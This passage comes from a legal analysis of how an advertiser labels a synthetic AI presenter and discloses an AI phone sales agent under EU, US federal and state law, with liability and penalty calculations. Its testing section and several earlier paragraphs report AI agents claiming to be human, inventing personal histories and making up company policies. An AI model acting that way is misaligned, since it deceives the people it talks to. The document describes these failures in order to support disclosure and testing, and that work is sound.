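A full sentence in the caption has a similar weakness. Social media apps usually show only the first line or two and hide the rest until someone taps "more". A label in the hidden part requires the kind of action that the EU's Code rules out. It also falls short of California's bill, which, as the Assembly committee described it in June, called for a disclosure that is "difficult to miss". The caption is also lost if someone downloads the video and posts it elsewhere.

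A label in the profile biography reaches only people who open the profile. The company pays to show its videos to strangers, most of whom will never open it. Writing "Karen is an AI character" in the biography is a useful addition to the labels on her posts, but it cannot replace them.

Hidden data in the video file cannot serve as the label, because viewers never see it. The company also should not rely on the platform to turn that data into a visible label, because editing or re-recording the video may remove the data.

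Even a label inside the picture can be covered or blend into the background. On many apps, buttons run down the right side of a vertical video and the caption covers the bottom. The Code suggests the top right corner as one possibility, but the company should check the finished advertisement in each app, on a small phone, before choosing a position. White letters would also be easy to miss against Karen's white bathroom tiles.

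### A label for Karen Miller

The company could use the following set:

- On screen, from the first frame to the last, "AI GENERATED" in large letters, with "This performance features a synthetic performer" directly underneath.
- In Karen's first line, "Hi, I'm Karen, an AI presenter."
- At the very start of each caption, "AI-generated presenter."
- At the start of a radio version, "This AI-generated performance features a synthetic performer."

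People who scroll away after two seconds will have time to read only the large letters, while those who stay can also read the sentence underneath. Keeping both on screen throughout means nobody has to guess how many seconds are enough, and the label will also appear in screenshots and clips. The words should sit on a solid dark strip so that they stay readable over the tiles. Karen's spoken line helps people who are listening without looking, and it explains "synthetic performer" in plainer words.

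The radio notice takes about three seconds to read aloud at 150 words a minute. In Europe, the company should translate everything except "AI", and replace "AI" too where national law requires it.

If the video shows Dana's photographs, the AI label could make viewers think they are AI-generated too. While the photographs fill the screen, the company should add the caption "Real photographs of Dana, a customer" and keep the AI label beside Karen or her name. The caption has to be true, since the label on Karen may make people more willing to believe anything described as real.

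### Testing it

AlgoSoc recommends testing labels on users before releasing them. The company could put a Karen video among ordinary posts in a mock social media feed and let people scroll through it on their own phones. It should not mention AI beforehand. Afterwards it should ask what they remember about the woman and whether she was a real person. It should ask whether they saw a label last, because that question reveals what the test is about. At least half of the participants should be over 50, because accuracy fell steeply with age in Kim and Kim's study.

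A second group should see the same video without the label, since some people will recognize Karen anyway. Suppose 80 of 100 people in the labeled group know that she is synthetic, compared with 30 of 100 in the other group. Without the label about 70 in 100 would have been mistaken, and the label corrected about 50 of them:

(80 − 30) / (100 − 30) ≈ 71 percent

With groups of 100, the figure of 80 could be off by about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to tell a good label from a poor one, but not to choose between two good ones.

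The laws do not set a pass mark, so the company should choose one before it sees the results. If people remember the label but still think Karen is real, the company should revise the wording. If they don't remember the label, the company should first try making it larger or moving it. The company should not run a label that failed the test, because a prosecutor could use the results to argue that the label was never conspicuous.

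## Disclosing an AI sales agent in conversation

The skin-cream company can check every word of Karen Miller's 30 videos before anyone sees them, but it can't do the same for phone calls, because the AI sales agent composes each reply during the call. The agent can tell a caller that it is human. If she says her rash started after her husband's funeral, it can answer that Karen is a widow too. Tilly Norwood's prompt included a fondness for small lies, but a language model can also invent details like this without instructions.

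Labelling the videos does not ensure that callers know they are talking to an AI. Some will have got the number from a friend, and others may know that the woman on the screen is synthetic but assume that people answer the phone. Unlike a viewer, a caller can ask, so the law can require the seller to answer truthfully as well as to give notice.

### The European rule on conversations

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, already in force, requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty applies whether or not the system resembles "existing persons", so it does not matter here whether Karen is a deep fake.

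The duty to disclose falls on the provider, whereas the duty to label deep fakes falls on the deployer. The skin-cream company is the provider if it had the phone agent developed and runs it under its own name. If it rents a finished product, the vendor is the provider. But under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a bought system, for example with new training data, and runs it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. It is unclear whether giving a rented agent Karen's voice and a long prompt counts as modifying it. The company should assume it does, since it can easily make sure the notice plays.

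The guidelines cover any AI system that can hold a real exchange with a person, including by phone. They do not cover a menu that tells callers to press 2 for refunds. They also do not cover a human salesperson who reads suggestions from an AI tool, because the caller is still dealing with a person. They still apply to an AI system's calls if a human supervisor could step in but normally doesn't.

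The agent must give notice no later than the first interaction. On the phone, this means a spoken statement at the beginning, and a distinctive tone alone is not enough. One prominent notice will usually do, but the European Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary where people run a greater risk of being misled, such as in health advice and complaints. Questions about a rash are close enough to health advice that Karen's agent should repeat the notice.

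The agent must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this. If a caller says "You must have been so relieved when yours cleared up", the agent has to tell her that it is AI, even though she didn't ask.

Disclosure is not required where the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The provider works out who is likely to use the system, then asks what an average member of that audience would notice. A coding tool sold only to programmers can qualify. The European Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", and says a provider cannot rely on it if the system is accessible to the public, including elderly people or children, to whom its nature is less obvious. A commentary published by Conventus Law (2026) on the May draft concluded that the exception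 was largely unavailable for systems aimed at a general audience.

That is a strict reading of a standard that assumes a reasonably alert person. A court might relax it for an agent with an obviously robotic voice, but that would hardly help in Karen's case, because the company chose a voice that sounds human.

### Saying whom the agent acts for

AI agents book, negotiate or buy things as well as talk. Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and also name its principal, the person or company it acts for. Karen's agent takes orders, so it has to name the skin-cream company.

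If an AI agent selling a cream gives only an invented name, such as "Karen Miller", the caller does not know who has her money or who owes her a refund. She might think Karen owns the business. The agent should name the company selling the cream, including when a marketing agency runs the phone line. This matters even more when the agent offers to "find the right cream for you", because the caller may think it is acting for her.

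The legal basis for this second duty is weaker. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. As Conventus Law notes, the AI Act never uses the word "agent", and the Commission considered adding rules on agents but decided not to. A court could hold that the guidelines go beyond the Act. For outgoing sales calls, though, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive already requires anyone who phones a consumer to sell something to say at the start who they are and whom they are calling for.

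Some callers may soon be AI systems sent by buyers to compare prices. Article 50(1) does not cover an exchange between machines whose output never reaches a person. But Karen's agent may be unable to tell whether a caller is human, and the European Commission wants such an agent to identify itself as AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a human. Giving the notice on every call is the simplest way to comply.

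### Bot laws in the United States

Four states have general laws on bots that sell things, and all four were in force in December 2026.

| State | When the bot must disclose | Must the seller intend to mislead? | Does it cover Karen's phone agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | When a reasonable consumer might otherwise think it is human | No | Yes |
| Utah | When a consumer clearly asks | No | Yes |
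| New Jersey | At the outset of any sales or advertising contact | No | Probably not, because it covers "online" bots |
| California | When the seller would otherwise be using it to deceive | Yes | Probably not, for the same reason |

California's law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, is the hardest to break. A seller violates it only by using a bot with intent to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, "for the purpose of knowingly deceiving the person about the content of ..." in order to encourage a purchase. A seller that discloses that it is using a bot is not liable under the section.

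Suppose the company also puts Karen in a chat window on its website, with the instruction "never admit that you are AI". The instruction is good evidence that the company meant to mislead visitors about what she is. But if everything she writes about the cream is true, the company can argue that it deceived nobody about the *content*. A prosecutor would have a much better case if Karen wrote that the cream had cleared her own rash. If the model denied being AI without being told to, it would be hard to show that the company intended to mislead anyone.

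The California law probably doesn't cover the phone agent. California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025), a bill to amend the law, defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, which an ordinary telephone call does not. According to the bill's record in California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), a committee held it in August 2025, and the legislative session has since ended. New Jersey Legislature's *Definitions relative to use of bots* defines "online" in much the same way, so New Jersey's law would cover the chat window but probably not the phone.

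The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) covers both written and spoken conversation. If the bot may lead a reasonable consumer to believe that she is dealing with a human, the seller must clearly notify her that she is not. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) adds that a plaintiff need not prove that the bot actually misled or injured anyone. The statute does not specify when the seller must give notice, but a seller that waits until after the order has let the caller buy under a false belief.

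Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires sellers to disclose an AI agent once a consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether she is talking to a human. "Are you a real person?" would count, but asking an agent named Karen whether she has children probably would not. The rule protects callers who are already suspicious but does little for those the voice has completely convinced, since they have no reason to ask. Sellers do have an incentive to disclose without being asked, because the state cannot bring an enforcement action over the duty if the AI clearly identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction.

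Utah has a stricter rule for regulated occupations. Professionals must disclose that they are using AI at the start of some sensitive interactions, including those that provide medical advice. The rule does not seem to cover a cream seller with no licensed professional on the line.

The company advertises in New York and California, but neither state has a bot law that clearly requires its phone agent to disclose that it is AI. The DLA Piper survey does not list New York among the states with general sales-bot laws, and New York's synthetic-performer law excludes audio-only performances. The FTC's deception test still applies, and DLA Piper reads it as requiring disclosure when the use of a bot is unexpected and material. People in Maine can also call the number, and the company usually cannot tell where a mobile caller is.

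### Newer state laws

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect, although lists of AI laws from early 2026 often include it. It would have required some businesses to disclose their use of AI in important decisions such as lending. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement in May and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Most of the recent legislative activity concerns companion chatbots, which hold continuing, often personal conversations with users. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, list twelve states with such laws. They say the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect and the rest take effect in 2027. However, Wiley's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* gives October 1, 2026 as the effective date of Connecticut's law.

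The wording of some of these laws could easily describe Karen. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover publicly available AI services that primarily simulate human conversation, even if they weren't designed as companions. But according to Tobey and colleagues, all twelve laws except Hawaii's make exceptions for business uses, so an agent that only sells cream should usually be exempt.

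That could change if the company let Karen's Instagram followers message her about their day, and she remembered their troubles and asked about them a week later. Washington's law, for example, exempts systems used only for customer service, as *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (National Law Review, 2026) notes, but a persona that befriends people in order to sell to them is doing more than customer service. Washington will require providers to give a notice at the start and every three hours, and to prevent a covered chatbot from expressly claiming to be human.

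### When the agent places the call

So far Karen's agent has only answered the phone. If it calls people back to offer a second jar, it also has to comply with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 federal law that restricts calls using "an artificial or prerecorded voice".

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (February 2024) that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A caller using one therefore needs the other person's prior express consent, and FCC rules require written consent for telemarketing. The call must begin by identifying the business responsible for it, and a sales call must offer a way to opt out of further calls. These requirements apply even if the agent can converse like a live employee. The FCC had earlier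 reached the same conclusion about calls on which a human picks recorded clips to play.

The ruling covers "real or artificially created human voices", so a call that uses Karen's blended voice needs consent whether or not that voice resembles anyone's.

Two later court decisions weakened the FCC's authority over these rules. In one of them, *McLaughlin* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow an agency's interpretation of a statute. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that this changes little for AI callers, because the word "artificial" is in the Act itself. That seems right, since a seller might persuade a judge that replies composed during the call are not "prerecorded" but would still have to explain how a computer-made voice is not artificial. In 2023, before the FCC ruled, the Ninth Circuit had also described an artificial voice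 as including one "originated by artificial intelligence".

The second decision concerned the FCC's written-consent requirement, which a man named Bradford relied on when he sued Sovereign Pest over prerecorded calls. According to Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (2026), the Act mentions only "prior express consent", and the Fifth Circuit ruled against Bradford, holding that spoken consent is enough even for telemarketing. The decision binds federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but not in New York or California, so the skin-cream company should still get consent in writing.

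The 2024 ruling does not require the agent to say it is AI. The company could get written consent, open with its own name, offer an opt-out and still leave people thinking Karen is human. In September 2024 the FCC proposed a disclosure rule in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), but a proposal has no force unless the agency adopts it.

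### What disclosure does to sales

A field experiment suggests why a seller might prefer not to disclose that its sales agent is an AI. In the experiment, reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu, 2019), a financial services company randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to structured sales calls from human workers or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Purchases fell by about 80 percent when it disclosed this before the conversation.

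The chatbot was equally competent whether or not customers were told it was a machine. But customers who knew were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure did less damage when it came later in the call or when the customer had used AI before.

That last result is a good reason to treat the figure as outdated. Far more people have used AI since 2019, and current voice agents can handle questions that a scripted bot could not. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment on job interviews with about 70,000 applicants. When the firm let some of them choose between a human interviewer and an AI voice agent, 78 percent chose the AI. Applicants interviewed by AI also received 12 percent more job offers. Job applicants are in a different position from shoppers, and they may have chosen the AI because it could interview them immediately.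 Still, the result is evidence against a general refusal to talk to AI agents.

This and the mixed results for AI labels on chatbots and advertisements suggest that disclosure still reduces sales, though probably by much less than 80 percent.

To measure the notice's effect on its own callers, the company would need a comparison group that hears no notice. Article 50(1) of the AI Act forbids this in Europe, and Maine's law forbids it when the voice could pass for human. The AI Act excludes scientific research, but not testing a sales system on real customers. The company could lawfully compare two wordings of the notice, or compare the disclosed agent with human staff.

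Even a modest loss of sales gives sellers a reason to hide that an agent is AI. Suppose 100 callers in every 1,000 would buy from an undisclosed agent, at a profit of $20 each. If disclosure reduced sales by 10 percent, it would cost the company $200 per 1,000 calls, and if it reduced them by 80 percent, it would cost $1,600. Hiding also seems safe, since callers who never realize that Karen is AI will not complain. A seller that discloses would also lose customers to a rival that does not, which is a good argument for requiring both to disclose.

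The same incentive encourages sellers to disclose as late as the law allows. Utah's rule lets them wait until someone asks, but the European rule does not. However, a seller that conceals the AI because disclosure would ruin its sales also strengthens the FTC's case that callers' mistaken belief that they are talking to a person is material.

### What the agent promises

Disclosure would not settle what happens if the agent misstates the refund policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot said that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

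Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to check one part of it against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded a total of C$812.02, including interest and fees.

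The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to reject. It did not depend on whether Moffatt thought the chatbot was human, so an "AI" label would not have protected the airline. Utah has written part of the same idea into statute, so in a case under its consumer protection laws, it is no defense that generative AI "made the violative statement". If Karen's agent offers a full refund to anyone whose rash persists, the company should expect to be held responsible for that offer.

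### An opening for Karen's phone agent

Suppose the skin-cream company is called Fennimore. Its agent could answer each call with these words:

"Hello, this is Karen, an AI agent selling skin cream for Fennimore. I'm a computer system, not a person. You can ask me anything about the cream, or say 'staff' to speak to a human."

The first two sentences take less than eight seconds to say at 150 words a minute, and they cover both disclosures in the European guidelines. "Not a person" matters because someone half listening could think "AI agent" means a human who sells AI. The offer to speak to a human must be true, so Fennimore needs staff to take those calls.

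If a caller asks "Are you a real person?", the agent should reply:

"No, I'm an AI system that Fennimore uses to sell its cream. I've never had a rash or used the cream. Would you like to speak to someone on our staff?"

The second sentence corrects anything the caller may have inferred from the videos. Fennimore should script this reply and play it whenever someone asks the question in any form, so that the model cannot improvise. The agent should also repeat that it is AI when a caller describes symptoms and before it takes an order. These reminders would help Fennimore qualify for Utah's protection. Many voice agents stop talking when a caller interrupts, so the software must finish the notice or restart it. For an outgoing call, Fennimore would also need prior consent and an opt-out.

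### Failures in testing and use

Several known failures are worth testing for before the line opens:

- The agent denies being AI. In 2024 reporters at *WIRED* told a sales and support bot from the start-up Bland AI to pose as a human calling from a children's dermatology office, and it complied. In later tests it denied being AI without any instruction to do so.
- The agent invents a body or a past. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop in 2025, the model told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.
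- The agent invents a policy under a human name. In April 2025 a support bot for the coding tool Cursor, signing itself "Sam", told users about a limit on devices that did not exist. The company apologized and began labeling its AI replies.
- The notice is too vague. The European Commission rejects the bare word "assistant", "this system uses LLMs" and "Services on this website use AI".
- The notice is somewhere the caller will not look, such as the terms and conditions.

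Fennimore should test the agent with indirect questions as well as direct ones, in every language it speaks, and late in long calls. A clean result needs many attempts. If the agent falsely claimed to be human on 1 percent of the occasions when someone asked, 300 test calls would still miss the fault about one time in twenty:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, about 50 of 5,000 callers who asked the question would hear a false answer. So Fennimore should keep checking transcripts after the launch and repeat the tests whenever it changes the prompt or the vendor updates the model.

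## Finding who is liable and what a breach costs

Suppose Fennimore skips all these precautions. It runs its 30 videos without a label, and Karen still says the cream cleared her rash. An agency wrote the scripts, a software company supplied the image generator, and a social media platform showed the videos. Nobody can sue Karen, so an authority has to decide which of these companies broke the law.

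| Company | New York | California, from January 2027 | FTC | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fennimore | Liable if it actually knows the performer is synthetic | Liable if it creates the video and causes its publication | Liable for deception, even without intent | Liable if it decides how to use the AI |
| The agency | Disputed | Liable if it creates the video and causes its publication | Liable if it writes the fake testimonial | Liable if it decides whether and how to use AI |
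| The toolmaker | Not covered | Not covered | Liable in a few situations | Must embed hidden marks |
| The platform | Exempt | Must act once it receives a court order | Section 230, a federal law, often protects it | A separate EU law often protects it until it knows |

### The advertiser, the agency and the persona's owner

New York's law applies to a business that "produces or creates" an advertisement for goods or services it deals in. Fennimore sells the cream, so the law covers it. Lawyers disagree about whether the law also covers the agency. Croke Fairchild thinks the duty falls mainly on the brand, because an agency sells advertising, not skin cream. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* suggests the law could cover anyone involved in making the advertisement. Croke Fairchild's reading fits the text better, since the statute refers to an advertisement for "any such property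 or service", meaning something the business itself deals in.

That reading could leave a gap. Suppose Fennimore pays the studio behind an established virtual influencer to devise and post an advertisement for the cream. The studio doesn't sell the cream, and Fennimore can argue that it didn't produce the advertisement. A court would probably answer that a company produces an advertisement when it pays for it and approves it. Fennimore's argument would be stronger if it never saw the post before publication.

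California's wording raises a similar problem. SB 1050 applies to a person who "create[s] and cause[s] to be published" an unlabeled advertisement. If the agency makes the video and Fennimore buys the airtime, each can argue that it did only one of these things. A court is unlikely to accept that argument from both of them, because the law would then fail to cover one of the most common arrangements in advertising. The argument isn't available to an agency that both makes the video and books the placements.

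The FTC has an easier case against the agency. Its rule on fake testimonials forbids any business to create one, even if it doesn't sell the product. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, an agency may also be liable for a deceptive endorsement if it knew or should have known it was deceptive.

Fennimore and its agency cannot use a contract to escape a penalty, but they can agree on who reimburses whom. The contract should also specify who adds the label, who checks it in each placement and who keeps the production records.

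### Toolmakers and the Rytr case

The company that made the image generator neither sells the cream nor places the videos, so the New York and California label laws do not cover it. The FTC can sometimes pursue such companies under a "means and instrumentalities" theory, by which a business breaks section 5 of the FTC Act if it gives others the means to deceive the public.

The FTC used this theory against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the September 2024 complaint was part of an enforcement sweep called Operation AI Comply. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, and that the feature had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC approved an order, over two dissents, banning the company from offering any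 service for generating reviews or testimonials.

One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman. The FTC then set the order aside, in a decision that Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported on December 22, 2025. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to review orders that burden AI innovation. But it rests mainly on the conclusion that the complaint had never described a violation. It recognizes at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable:

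- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break section 5.

The complaint against Rytr fitted none of these. It did not allege that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or even that anyone had published a false review. Ferguson had argued in dissent that the same theory would make manufacturers of pencils, printers and billboards liable.

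The comparison with pencils goes too far, since a pencil cannot invent a detailed account of a rash. But the complaint had a serious flaw. Although a subscriber who generates 1,000 reviews looks suspicious, the FTC still needed evidence of what the subscriber did with them.

The theory survives, so a toolmaker's liability depends on what it supplies and what it knows. The maker of a general avatar generator is probably safe from liability because the tool has many honest uses. A service that sold ready-made "satisfied customers", with scripts about products they had never used, would be supplying deceptive material. A vendor whose staff helped Fennimore make Karen's story about her rash more convincing would have reason to know how Fennimore planned to use it.

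### Platforms and other media

New York's exemption for media originally depended on correcting the problem within five days of written notice. Croke Fairchild notes that the legislature dropped this condition and that several published summaries still describe it. New York officials therefore cannot use section 396-b to make a platform remove Karen.

In California a court can order the content removed, though online platforms may resist. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of somebody else's content. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a defamation judgment against a former client, along with an order telling Yelp, which was not a party to the case, to remove the client's reviews. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the order against Yelp, and the lead opinion relied on Section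 230. A platform could make the same argument against a removal order under SB 1050. Section 230 protects only online services, so a television station could not use this argument.

Section 230 does not cover content that the platform helped to create. If Fennimore used a stock presenter from the platform's own AI tool, the platform's protection would probably depend on how much it contributed to the content. The platform takes less risk by supplying a face on request than by writing the line about the rash.

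In the EU, the Digital Services Act usually protects a platform from liability for illegal content it hosts until the platform learns of the content. The platform must then act quickly to keep that protection.

### Who can bring a case

New York's law does not name an enforcer or expressly give private individuals a right to sue. Croke Fairchild expects the state's attorney general to enforce it under a general power to pursue illegal business conduct. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* leaves open the possibility of enforcement by another state authority. In California, the attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can seek penalties without having to find a buyer who lost money.

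A buyer who sues has to show an injury, and the two states define it differently. New York's consumer protection law requires some harm beyond the deception. In *Small v. Lorillard* (1999), smokers asked for their money back, saying they would not have bought cigarettes if the manufacturers had told the truth about addiction. New York's highest court rejected the claim because the smokers treated the deception itself as the injury. A New Yorker whose rash cleared up with the cream would probably lose for the same reason. She would have a stronger case if she could prove that Fennimore was able to charge more because Karen seemed human.

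California law makes it easier for buyers to sue. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a company had labeled its locks "Made in U.S.A." although they contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the state's supreme court held that buyers could sue if they had relied on the label and would not otherwise have bought them. A buyer who would have refused to buy from a synthetic presenter could make the same argument about Karen. The buyer might still recover very little, because the court would have to decide how much less the cream was worth to that buyer.

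The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected public prosecutors to bring almost all cases under SB 1050, but ArentFox Schiff warns that the law makes private litigation possible. A single buyer is unlikely to sue over one jar of cream, but *Kwikset* makes a class action plausible.

Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, but consumers cannot. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court held that someone suing for false advertising must show that the misrepresentation injured their sales or commercial reputation. A rival skin-cream company could do this by showing that Karen's story about her rash took away its customers. It would have more trouble suing over the missing label, because the Act covers misrepresentations about goods, services or commercial activities, and the rival would need evidence that buyers cared whether the presenter was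 human.

An actress who lost the job to Karen has also lost income, but she lost it because Fennimore chose not to hire anyone, rather than because viewers were mistaken about Karen. *Lexmark* is therefore of little help to her.

In Europe, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority and does not need to show an injury. Consumer organizations can bring collective actions under the Act. Individual buyers can seek compensation or a price reduction under national laws that implement the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

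### What performers have bargained for

Union contracts can give performers a claim even when no one was deceived. SAG-AFTRA's agreement with the studios runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, reports that 91.42 percent of voters approved it with turnout of 19.25 percent, so about 18 percent of eligible members voted for it.

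According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a studio must show that a synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" even compared with a digital replica. If altering a human actor's performance would work just as well, the studio should do that. In arbitration, the union can seek more than the wages a human would have earned. If damages were limited to those wages, breaking the agreement would cost a studio no more than keeping it.

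Fennimore makes advertisements, which fall under a different contract, the Commercials Contract. It took effect in April 2025 and lasts three years. According to SAG-AFTRA's summary (2025), an advertiser or agency that has signed it may not use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially" to save money on performers. If it does, it must pay the union's benefit plans what a human would have earned in the role.

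The contract also requires payments when the producer uses a synthetic persona for reasons other than saving money. If a human performer covered by the contract also appears on camera, the producer pays the benefit funds 1.5 session fees, plus any use fees that apply. If no such performer appears, as in Karen's videos, the producer must negotiate the amount. A producer who prompts a generator with a particular performer's name, voice or picture must get that performer's consent and pay at least one session fee.

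Under the contract, a figure is not a synthetic performer if a human performer voices it. Fennimore could avoid these payments by hiring an actress to speak Karen's lines, which would give one performer work.

Labeling Karen as synthetic would not excuse a breach of this contract. But the money goes to benefit funds rather than to deceived buyers, and a company that never signed the contract owes nothing under it.

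### What the penalties add up to

New York's penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each one after that. The statute does not specify whether a violation is a video, a placement or a day, which greatly affects the total. California and the FTC set maximum amounts per violation, so totals calculated from them are also maximums.

| Law | Each of 30 videos is a violation | Each of 360 placements is a violation |
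|---|---|---|
| New York label law | $1,000 + (29 × $5,000) = $146,000 | $1,000 + (359 × $5,000) = $1,796,000 |
| California label law | 30 × $2,500 = $75,000 | 360 × $2,500 = $900,000 |
| FTC rule on fake testimonials | 30 × $53,088 = $1,592,640 | 360 × $53,088 = $19,111,680 |

The last column counts all 360 placements in each jurisdiction. If only 120 of them reached New York, that state's figure would fall to $596,000.

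Counting videos fits New York's wording better than counting placements. The duty applies to a business that produces or creates an advertisement, and showing the same video again doesn't create a new advertisement. Prosecutors in California have a better argument for counting placements, because causing publication is part of the violation there.

TechNet's coalition feared that California would go further and count each viewing of an advertisement as a separate violation. It asked for a total cap of $25,000 and 30 days to correct mistakes, but the legislature granted neither. The fear has some basis. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $1,250 for each of 241,630 violations, or about $302 million.

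A missing label on an otherwise truthful video is much less serious than hiding the risks of an implant. The seriousness and willfulness of the conduct, how long it lasted and the company's assets are among the factors a judge must consider, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. But California's False Advertising Law has a separate civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, which prosecutors can seek on top of the one in the table. That would double California's ceilings to $150,000 and $1.8 million. A violation is also a misdemeanor, punishable by up to six months in jail.

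The FTC's maximum penalty has stayed at $53,088 since January 2025. Federal agencies normally raise such figures every year for inflation, but a Federal Register notice (2026) cites White House budget guidance to keep the 2025 levels because there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026. The penalty here is for Karen's false testimonial, not for the missing label, and the FTC must prove the required knowledge. It can also ask a court to order refunds for buyers. If Fennimore settled and later broke the resulting order, it could owe up to $53,088 for each new violation, and each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation (Mondaq, *Show Me the Money*).

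The maximum EU fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If Fennimore has 100 employees and a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine is €1.2 million. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million for the same videos.

Whether these sums deter anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose leaving off the label brings Fennimore 50 extra orders for every 10,000 viewers, at a profit of $20 each, or $1,000 in total. If New York were certain to impose its $146,000 penalty, Fennimore would break even at 1.46 million viewers. If the chance were one in ten, it would break even on average at 146,000 viewers, which a national campaign could reach in a day.

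### Proving that Karen is synthetic

An investigator cannot prove that Karen is synthetic just by watching her, since people often fail to spot AI-generated videos. A better first step is to ask Fennimore for the presenter's name, her contract and a record of her pay. Fennimore would normally have all three for a real presenter. Prompts, rejected versions and software invoices can then show how Fennimore made her.

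These records can also prove the actual knowledge that New York requires. If the agency holds all the prompts, an email from Fennimore asking it to "regenerate her with darker hair" would be enough to show that Fennimore knew.

The hidden data that California's AI Transparency Act requires may also help. Since August 2, 2026, developers of generators with more than a million monthly users have had to include their name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, where technically feasible. They must also offer a free tool that checks whether their system made or altered a file. An investigator could run Karen's video through the tool, then demand the developer's records for that identifier. A developer that leaves out the data faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

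The data shows that AI made or altered the file, but it doesn't prove that Karen is synthetic, because a video of a real actress in an AI-generated bathroom could carry the same data. If the data is missing, Karen could still be synthetic, because Fennimore may have used a smaller generator that the law does not cover, or removed the data by re-recording the screen.

A prosecutor must also show that nobody would recognize Karen as a particular real person. Fennimore could dispute this by naming someone Karen resembles, but that person might then have a right-of-publicity claim unless she had consented.

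### Operators who are anonymous or abroad

If an unknown seller runs Karen's account from another country, the seller may have given the platform a false name but still has to collect buyers' money somewhere. An investigator can follow card payments and request the platform's billing records. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to show users on whose behalf an advertisement appears and, if different, who paid for it, but this information helps only if the advertiser told the truth.

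A seller in another country can still be subject to US or EU law. The FTC Act covers foreign conduct that causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States, and the AI Act can cover businesses outside the EU. Collecting a penalty is much harder, because courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties.

Removing the advertisement may be more realistic. SB 1050 lets a prosecutor use a preliminary injunction against the creator without waiting for a full trial. The platform must then remove the video, subject to any Section 230 defense. But the order has to identify the advertisement, and within minutes the seller can generate a new woman to read the same script. The prosecutor might then need another order.

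As of early December 2026, no penalty appeared to have been publicly reported under New York's law, which had been in force for six months, or for an unlabeled deep fake under Article 50, which had applied for four. California's law had not yet taken effect. Advertisers may be complying, officials may be settling matters privately, or nobody may have looked very hard for violations.

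## Choosing duties for deception that harms no depicted person

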